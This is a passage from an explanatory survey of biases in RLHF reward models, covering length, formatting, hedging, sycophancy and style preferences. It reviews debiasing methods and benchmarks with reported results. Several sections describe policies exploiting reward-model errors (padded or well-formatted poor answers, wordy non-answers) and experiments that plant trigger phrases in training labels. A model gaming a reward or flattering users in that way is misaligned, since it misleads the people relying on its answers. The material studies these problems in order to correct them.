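| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing the data and splitting the score each removed nearly all of the correlation with length but made the reward model less accurate overall. Both methods greatly reduced errors on length-neutral pairs and more than doubled errors on length-sensitive pairs.

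The adaptive method keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

R = Q + g(prompt) · L.

The adaptive method was the only correction that raised accuracy, by about one percentage point. It also did best when the researchers trained policies and had GPT-4o compare them with a policy from the ordinary reward model. Its policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%. The balanced-data policy averaged 125 tokens per response, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so balancing appears to have overcorrected.

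These accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct. If some judges chose longer answers out of habit, some of ODIN's errors in the table are the correction its designers wanted, and some of the adaptive method's gain comes from learning the habit. Held-out labels from the same judges can't show whether this happened. The policy results are a partial check, although GPT-4o may favour long answers too. Bu and colleagues also say that the unwanted drift towards length doesn't occur with every model and dataset.

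### Penalising every kind of dependence

Mutual information can detect the relationship that correlation missed in the example with 40, 80 and 120 words. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It is about 0.92 bits in that example.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, build a training objective from it, called DIR:

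maximise I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; bias).

I stands for mutual information and λ sets the strength of the correction. Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so the researchers use bounds. They use a lower bound for the first term, and maximising it is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. They use an upper bound for the second, which relies on a small classifier trained to predict a pair's bias label from the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. Training the reward model then changes those representations so that the classifier gives the correct label no higher probability than labels from other pairs in the batch. Training alternates between the two models because the bound is reliable only if the classifier predicts well.

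Developers have to label the bias in every training pair. For length, the label records only whether the preferred response is longer than the rejected one, because predicting an exact word count from the representation is too difficult. This loses some of the method's advantage over a correlation, since a pair gets the same label whether the preferred response is longer by one word or by a thousand.

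DIR reduced the correlation between score and length on a test of reward models to 0.468, from 0.533 with ordinary training. This was the lowest correlation among the methods compared, but most of it remained. The preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), so the bias had not come from a simple excess of long preferred responses. A policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% before reinforcement learning and 63.9% with the adaptive method of Bu and colleagues.

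DIR was much more effective against formatting. After the researchers planted a small number of misleading labels, an ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the format-biased training examples worked about as well but lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

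The researchers also added the phrase "Yes, you are right." more often to preferred responses than to rejected ones, then tested the models with the phrase in the rejected response. When 40% of the training data contained the phrase, with 70% of those cases having it in the preferred response, accuracy was 82.6% for ordinary training, 87.2% for InfoRM and 88.6% for DIR. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the whole representation without targeting a particular bias. DIR beat it in eight of nine settings. DIR reduced each bias less when it penalised length and the phrase together than when it penalised that bias alone.

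*Beyond Reward Hacking* penalises dependence with a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy, which finds the smooth function whose average differs most between two groups. If no smooth function can separate the representations of short responses from those of long ones, the reward can't depend on length overall.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* acknowledges that independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance under its assumptions but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a reward model scores short mathematical answers 0 and long ones 1, but short conversational answers 1 and long ones 0. If the two kinds of question are equally common, half of the short answers and half of the long ones score 1, so reward and length are independent. Yet changing the length of any answer changes its score. Li and colleagues argue that matching distributions can also be too strict, giving similar scores to responses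 that differ in quality.

### Separating causal factors without naming the bias

CausalRM does not require anybody to name the bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the network's representation of a response into a causal part, z_c, and a non-causal part, z_nc. Only the causal part feeds the reward. Training minimises

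preference loss + λ₁ · KL(z_c) + λ₂ · KL(z_nc) + λ₃ · reconstruction error − λ₄ · adversary's loss.

The preference loss is the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Each KL term limits how much information its part can carry, which should make the causal part drop details that don't help predict preferences. The reconstruction error measures how far the two parts together are from reproducing the original representation, and minimizing it keeps them from discarding everything. The adversary is an extra scoring head whose parameters are trained to predict the judges' choices from z_nc. The rest of the network is trained to make those predictions fail, which removes information about preferences from the non-causal part.

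Yang and colleagues tested it with another planted phrase. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. The table shows accuracy on these tests and how much it differs from the accuracy of a model of the same type trained on unaltered data.

| Reward model | In distribution | Out of distribution |
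|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.2% (−11.4 points) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

GoalRM learns representations by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. CausalRM lost far less accuracy on average than any alternative, although it lost 3.6 points on one of the four out-of-distribution datasets. The researchers describe the phrase as sycophantic, but a reward model could learn to ignore one fixed phrase and still favour responses that agree with the user.

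It's unclear why CausalRM works. If long answers usually win in the training data, length helps predict the judges' choices. The preference loss therefore favours putting length in the causal part, and the adversary helps remove it from the non-causal part. In the packing robot's data, shape predicts the choices just as well as function does, so the objective doesn't favour function over shape. The limit on information may help when the spurious feature predicts preferences less well than real quality does, as the planted phrase probably did.

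The method also improved accuracy on unaltered data, from 83.0% to 85.6% on unfamiliar mathematics problems and from 59.7% to 62.3% on unfamiliar dialogue. Reinforcement learning with CausalRM raised policy accuracy on familiar mathematics benchmarks from 66.9% to 74.0%, while the ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8% and InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%. InfoRM's reward model was only 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on the fixed test pairs, so it would have been hard to predict from that test how badly its policy would do.

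### What a guarantee requires

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines when the relevant factors can provably be recovered. The paper assumes that hidden factors generate each piece of text. Some depend on a measured stand-in for the bias, such as length or the presence of a phrase, and the rest don't. The first theorem shows that a model fitted to the text and the measurements can recover exactly the information in the factors that don't depend on the stand-in, though perhaps in a different form.

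The theorem requires the hidden factors to be recoverable from the text, and the biased factors to change noticeably as the stand-in changes. It also assumes the fitted model matches the true distribution, which in practice takes plenty of data and a sufficiently flexible network. Under its definition, a factor is "bias-free" only if it is independent of the stand-in. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness isn't independent of length, so the method may discard it. ODIN has the same drawback.

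A second theorem does not need the stand-in and relies instead on differences between the people who label the data. If each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and the weights vary enough between labellers, then the factors that all the labellers use can be recovered. These match the relevant factors only if every labeller cares about every relevant factor and no irrelevant factor influences all of them. For example, if one teacher judges art supplies by function and shape and another by function and colour, only function is recovered, because it is the only factor they share. But if every teacher also happens to favour thin objects, shape is wrongly treated as relevant.

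The researchers tested only the version with a measured stand-in, which they call CARD. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers in training but not in testing. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, a pattern the researchers then weakened or reversed. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the different tests.

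| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The ordinary model and the one with maximum mean discrepancy did worse than chance on the shoe reviews because they followed the colour and size rule after it had reversed. CARD did better than chance, but its 60% accuracy is still low for deciding whether a review is positive. Most of its improvement came without discarding the biased factors, since a reward model trained on all the factors CARD recovered already reached 55%. Discarding the biased ones added only five points, though it reduced a separate measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15.

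### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a simpler precaution that requires no knowledge of the bias. Developers train several reward models with different random seeds and use their average score, or the lowest one if they want to be cautious. Suppose model i gives a response the score

true reward + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is the model's own error. Averaging M models with independent errors of equal size divides the standard deviation of those errors by √M. It has no effect on b. If the shared error adds 2 points to every long answer and each model's own errors have a standard deviation of 1, averaging 25 models reduces the latter to 0.2 and leaves the 2 points untouched. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, since all 25 scores include the same 2 points.

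Whether an ensemble helps the packing robot depends on how its members differ. If three models end up with function and shape weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), which gives clay and toothbrush equal ratings. Developers could also see from the disagreement that the data hadn't determined how much each feature should count. But if all three start from the same vision network, and that network represents shape strongly, they may all end up near (0.5, 1.5). The average would then favor the toothbrush too, and developers would see no disagreement that could reveal the mistake.

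WARM, a method from 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring a response takes no more compute than usual. In the two-weight example, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the models' outputs. The scores can differ in a neural network, but if every model has learned to reward length, there is no reason to expect averaging their weights to remove that bias.

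*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) sums up earlier work, including WARM, as showing that ensembles can slow the exploitation of a reward model's errors but not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues' models, for example, all gave a high score to the same wordy non-answer. Ensemble members from different pretraining runs should share fewer errors, but they will still share any that come from the labels.

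Removing a shared error takes new information, such as examples that expose it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* adds adversarial examples to the training data and reports that the resulting models are harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of such examples after training to edit the reward model's scoring layer, and reports better results than fine-tuning.

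## Can a known bias be removed from a finished reward model?

Many developers use a reward model that somebody else trained and may lack the data or computing power to retrain it. If they discover that it favours long answers, they can still edit its internal activations or adjust its scores. Both methods require knowing which bias to correct.

### Deleting a direction

A language reward model computes its score from the activations of its last layer, which are a long list of numbers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, treat a bias as a direction in the space of these activations. To find it, they collect examples with and without the suspected feature and compute a difference-of-means probe,

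p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), scaled to length 1,

where h⁺ stands for the activations of examples with the feature and h⁻ for those without it. They then replace the activations h of every new response with

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

The product p · h measures how far the activations extend along p, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the edit removes everything along p. To remove several directions at once, the researchers first make the probes perpendicular to one another to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

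Suppose the packing robot's reward model has only two activations, function and shape, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer who compares sticks and blocks of the same clay gets averages of (1, 1) and (1, 0), so p = (0, 1) and the edit deletes only shape. If the engineer compares paintbrushes with mugs instead, the averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and p = (0.71, 0.71) contains as much function as shape. A toothbrush has h = (0, 1), so p · h = 0.71 and the edit gives h′ = (0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 0.5), for a score of 0.5.

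| Object (function, shape) | Original score | Edited, probe from clay sticks and blocks | Edited, probe from paintbrushes and mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintbrush (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clay block (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toothbrush (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mug (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Editing with the first probe corrects the ranking. The second probe also captures quality, so editing with it removes the correct part of the reward too, and the robot now ranks the toothbrush first and the clay last. Even a probe that captures only shape can't add what the reward model didn't learn in training. If the original weights had been (0, 2), removing shape would leave every object with a score of zero.

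When the scoring layer is a weighted sum with weights w, a full-strength edit subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from each score. The factor w · p is positive if the model rewards the feature and negative if it penalises it, so the edit lowers the scores of long answers in a model that rewards length and raises them in one that penalises it.

### Newer models that penalise long answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found length biases in both directions. One was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four were recent, and some were near the top of public rankings. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, a language model wrote a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then padded the correct answer to about 477 words. The length probe compared the short and padded correct answers, which held correctness constant.

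The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

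The DeBERTa model recognised long correct answers only because of their length. After the edit, it did no better than guessing whether the correct answer was long or short, which accurately reflects its ability to judge mathematics. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a wrong answer above a correct one that went on too long. The edit recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of them, but the gain for the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, was too small to be statistically significant.

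Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, and Bu and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when they balanced their training data by length. But the finished models being compared differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation. Padding may also make an answer worse to read, in which case some penalty is fair, but a penalty large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one is harder to defend.

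### What the edit costs elsewhere

A probe built from school mathematics data might remove information that is useful for other tasks. With the length probe, mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. The two Skywork 8B models barely changed, while AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8% to 77.9% and DeBERTa from 26.4% to 24.2%.

Fein and colleagues describe this as statistically non-inferior, meaning they could rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, since the top five models on the public leaderboard were only about 5 points apart. An edit could drop a model from first place to fifth and still pass.

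The probe generalised beyond mathematics. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models it rose, with the largest increase in AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.369 to 0.441. An edit that gives points back to long answers would be expected to raise the correlation. Zero correlation is a poor target because the longer responses in a test may be better.

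The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with 64 answers to each of 807 new mathematics questions. Mean accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points. Before the correction, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length among answers to the same question, so there was little bias to remove. Their bias against long answers apparently matters when someone pads an answer to nearly three times its normal length, but much less among the unpadded answers a small language model writes.

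For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built new probes from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. For four of the reward models, the edited model's selections beat the original model's slightly more than half the time after adjustment for length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won only 46.2% of the time. Long and short responses can differ in quality as well as length, so the probe may have had the same fault as the one built from paintbrushes and mugs.

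### Hedged answers and stated confidence

People want language models to express uncertainty when they aren't sure, but reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and compared them with plain versions. On average, the reward models scored a correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. After they removed a hedging direction, this drop ranged from 1.8 points to slightly below zero.

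The edit also made the reward model's scores depend on whether hedging was warranted, a signal the bias had hidden. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether it could pick out the correct answer (99.7%) or not (98.6%). After the edit, it favoured the plain version 65.4% of the time when it could pick out the answer and 33.7% of the time when it couldn't. The drawback is that it now often favoured the hedged version of answers it could pick out, when it should always have favoured the plain one.

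The effect carried over to RewardBench 2. In 257 cases where the edit changed which response won, GPT-5.1 rated the new winner as expressing more uncertainty than the old one (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale).

Stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on the questions they could judge. The table gives the correlation, where higher is better, for three of the models at different edit strengths.

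| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

In the two Llama models, the full edit removed most of the useful relationship between confidence and correctness. The direction carried both a bias and useful information in these models, and only a partial edit helped. A developer would need labelled test questions to find the right edit strength for each model.

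The models were also biased by the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The DeBERTa model did best when the correct option came last, while the others did better when it came first than when it came last. Deleting the position directions reduced the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on school mathematics, but the smallest Skywork model's spread fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

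### Why agreement with the user resisted the edit

The same method did not work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could judge correctly and added a user's suggestion to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 12". When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models scored agreement with it highest in anywhere from 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

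They then built a probe from responses that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion, and deleted the direction it found. The table shows the results on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Harmful agreement means accepting a wrong suggestion on a question the model could judge by itself. Useful agreement means accepting a correct suggestion on a question the model would otherwise have got wrong.

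| Reward model | Harmful agreement | Useful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Useful agreement fell by more percentage points than harmful agreement in every row. On school mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B's harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

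This bias is hard to remove because a user's suggestion is also evidence about the answer. A reward model that can't solve a problem should give some weight to what the user thinks, but the probe direction covers both deserved and undeserved agreement. To remove only the undeserved kind, the two would have to differ in the model's activations. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that separated long answers from short ones reached 0.84 to 1.00.

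An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to give each response a sycophancy score S and subtracted it from the reward:

R̂ = R − λS.

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, after the user had claimed to like or dislike the poem. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the original reward selected comments that depended more on the user's opinion, while the corrected reward selected comments that depended on it less.

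The difference probably has two causes. A projection can only reduce the reward for agreement to zero, whereas a large enough λ makes the reward model penalize agreement. More importantly, whether a user likes a poem shouldn't change an assessment of it, so the test had few cases where agreeing with the user was useful. Papadatos and Freedman didn't test whether the penalty would also make a reward model ignore a user who was right, and they left measuring any loss of performance to later work.

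Fein and colleagues put one more bias in the resistant group, a preference for the styles of particular language models. They measured how typical 4,800 responses were of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and compared this with the reward. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Preferences for other styles varied between reward models. For example, how typical a response was of Gemma-2-9B had a correlation of −0.23 with DeBERTa's scores and 0.05 with Skywork-Llama-8B's. Some of these preferences could be fair, since text that a better model would be likely to write may be better text. That possibility also makes the bias hard to remove, because removing the style could remove the quality too.

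### Suppressing a few narrow features

If one direction mixes bias with quality, dividing the activations more finely might separate them. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with headings and bold text and the other plain. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting and set them to zero whenever the reward model ran. One candidate feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

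On RM-Bench, which varies the formatting of right and wrong answers, the edit raised the average accuracy of six reward models by 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better formatting. It lowered average accuracy by 5.1 points when the right answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 point when the formatting matched. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed. The edit is worthwhile if a policy is likely to use formatting to disguise poor answers, which is a real risk once training rewards this.

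Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer they targeted. This reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, which they attribute to a direction that mixes format with content. The failure is weaker evidence against projection than it might seem, because this edit subtracts the same vector from every response, even one with no formatting, whereas a projection removes only as much of the direction as a response contains. For one of the six models, from Skywork, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when the right answer had the better formatting and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% when the wrong one did, so the edit had mostly reversed the model's bias.

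### Subtracting what length predicts

Some developers can see only a reward model's scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct length bias without access to the model's internals. They assume that each score is the sum of a sound reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x).

To estimate b, they collect many scored responses and use LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing) to find the typical score at each length. LOWESS fits a separate straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses of similar length and less to outliers. They then subtract the fitted value from each score.

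Suppose 100-word responses typically score 1 and 300-word responses typically score 3. Before calibration, a 300-word response scoring 3.5 beats a 100-word response scoring 2. Calibration subtracts the typical score for each length, leaving the long response with 0.5 and the short one with 1, so the short one wins. Because the fitted curve can bend, this method can also remove the kind of bias that a correlation missed in the example with 40, 80 and 120 words.

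Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Combining it with a simple length penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated rewards to select preference pairs for training policies with DPO. Compared with using the original rewards, this raised length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 policy and about 7 points for a Gemma 2 policy. The length adjustment favours methods that control length, but the calibrated policies also lost less accuracy on eight standard benchmarks than policies trained with the original rewards.

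Calibration assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. If longer answers are better for some kinds of question, calibration also subtracts the part of their higher score that reflects better quality, as ODIN can. Projection has an advantage when the engineer can build pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality, as with the long and short correct answers in mathematics.

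### When the bias points the other way

The usual remedy for length bias is a fixed penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. This is suited only to reward models that favor long answers and score on similar scales. If a model already favors short answers, the penalty makes the bias worse, and if its scores are large, the penalty may have no noticeable effect. Huang and colleagues found both problems. Their calibration adapts to each model by fitting its curve of reward against length before correcting the scores, and it reversed few preferences in models with little bias in either direction.

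A single model can also favour a feature on some prompts and penalise it on others. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models in Fein and colleagues' study gave higher scores to longer responses overall but penalised long correct answers in mathematics. Calibration fitted to the overall pattern would lower the scores of long responses and so increase the penalty in mathematics. This matters particularly for best-of-N selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt. In that setting, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that calibration could remove the overall correlation with length while strengthening the correlation within prompts.

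An edit made for one model may not suit another, even if the sign is the same. When Sun and colleagues applied the formatting features from the Skywork model to the Tulu reward model, Tulu's accuracy on cases with well-formatted wrong answers rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%, whereas features chosen for Tulu itself had raised it to 68.1%. Both models represent formatting in similar ways but use it differently.

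### Changing the weights of a readable reward

A developer can read the sign of a bias directly if the reward is a sum of named criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. A language model turned the document into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The experiments used the 89 that varied enough to matter or that the researchers wanted to adjust. The reward is

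r = Σ βⱼφⱼ,

where φⱼ is a response's score on criterion j and βⱼ is its weight. To set the initial weights, they had a language model rank responses according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to the rankings with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model.

They did this separately for three language models, each of which scored and ranked responses for its own reward. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but its fitted weight was positive for Gemma 3, so that reward encouraged it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. With an ordinary reward model, someone would have had to suspect this bias and design a test to find it.

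Measuring sycophancy from a single response is difficult, since praise may be deserved. The grader therefore obtains a second response to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and scores how far the original has moved towards what the user wanted to hear. To correct the reward, Gaebler and colleagues subtract a penalty:

r′ = r − βσ(g₁ + g₂).

g₁ measures movement towards the user's opinion, and g₂ measures movement away from it. σ is the normal spread of the rewards, and β sets the strength of the correction. Including g₂ guards against the kind of overcorrection that affected length, because a policy can't gain by contradicting the user without good reason.

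The researchers used the corrected reward to pick the best response from a pool for each of 1,000 prompts about poems and mathematical solutions, then fine-tuned each language model on the selected responses. To test the resulting policies, they asked each one to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. A stronger sycophancy penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three policies, including for written arguments, which were not in the fine-tuning data. At the highest penalty strengths, the gap was smaller than in any existing model they compared. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes, and a heavy penalty can then favour a response whose sycophancy the grader has underestimated.

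This evidence is about policies and, like the test with poems, concerns opinions that should carry no weight. The criterion would also count a response as sycophantic if it changed because the user pointed out a real error, so the method may have the same problem with useful agreement that projection did.

Developers can also prevent wrong signs by requiring the weight of every undesirable criterion to be zero or less when they fit the reward. This version gave similar results. The choice of criteria can itself keep out a bias. When Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour jobs that match gender stereotypes, policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while policies trained with the readable reward changed little. One of its criteria records whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but none records which gender benefits,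 so the reward had little way to learn the stereotype.

A readable reward doesn't repair an existing reward model, however, because developers have to build it from the start. They also have to pay for a language model to grade every response on dozens of criteria. They can't adjust how the reward treats a behaviour that the criteria leave out, and a policy may learn to exploit that omission. The experiments only selected from fixed pools of responses, which gives a policy far less opportunity to find such gaps than reinforcement learning would.

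## How is a reward model tested in a new domain?

After correcting a reward model or moving it to a new setting, a developer needs to check whether its scores are accurate. Some tests compare the scores with labelled examples. Others compare the whole reward function with a known correct one, evaluate the behaviour of a policy that optimises the learned reward, or alter the input to see which features the score depends on. A reward model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

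### Accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar text

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are. The Bradley-Terry model converts this difference into a probability that the higher-scoring behaviour is preferred. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the judge prefers the higher-scoring behaviour. For example, among pairs where the probability is 80%, the judge should prefer that behaviour 80% of the time.

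The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts pairs into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each band. If confidence and accuracy are both 60% for half the pairs, and confidence is 90% but accuracy is 70% for the other half, the error is 10%.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests a small reward model trained partly on English summaries by translating the articles, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

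| Articles | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced the model's accuracy more than translating the articles did, and it left the model overconfident. When the researchers replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the articles were completely random. Nobody can check a summary against an article of random words, so the model was probably judging the summaries partly by how they read, which may also help explain why translating the articles had only a small effect.

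The model was poorly calibrated on lightly scrambled summaries but better calibrated than normal on heavily scrambled ones, because its confidence eventually fell as far as its accuracy. Calibration means little without accuracy, since a model that is 50% confident in every choice and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Current benchmarks

The original RewardBench became too easy for the best models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the original's pairs with sets of four responses, only one of them right, so that guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. Part of that drop comes from the larger sets, since a model with an independent 90% chance of beating each wrong response beats all three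 only 73% of the time.

The top model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Progress since then looks slow. A 27-billion-parameter model in *Skill-RM* (2026) reached 85.0%.

One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would score lower on this test, although ordinary accuracy would not reveal that preference.

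*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests style more directly. It gives each prompt a right and a wrong response, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to the correct explanation, 4.47 to one that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation.

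Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Hard accuracy is measured on the three where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, easy accuracy on the three where the right response does, and normal accuracy on the three where the styles match. The table shows these accuracies for the best model of 2024, along with later results from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

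| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B with ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The last model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, is almost as accurate on hard comparisons as on easy ones. The Gemma model was trained on a much smaller public dataset and still does worse than guessing when the wrong answer looks better. Developers can therefore avoid most of this bias, but ordinary training methods and data still produce it.

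A high score may also depend on quirks of the benchmark. In the original RewardBench, every right answer to a mathematics question appears in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The benchmark applies 28 such changes, including typos, paraphrases and renamed variables in code, that should not affect which response wins.

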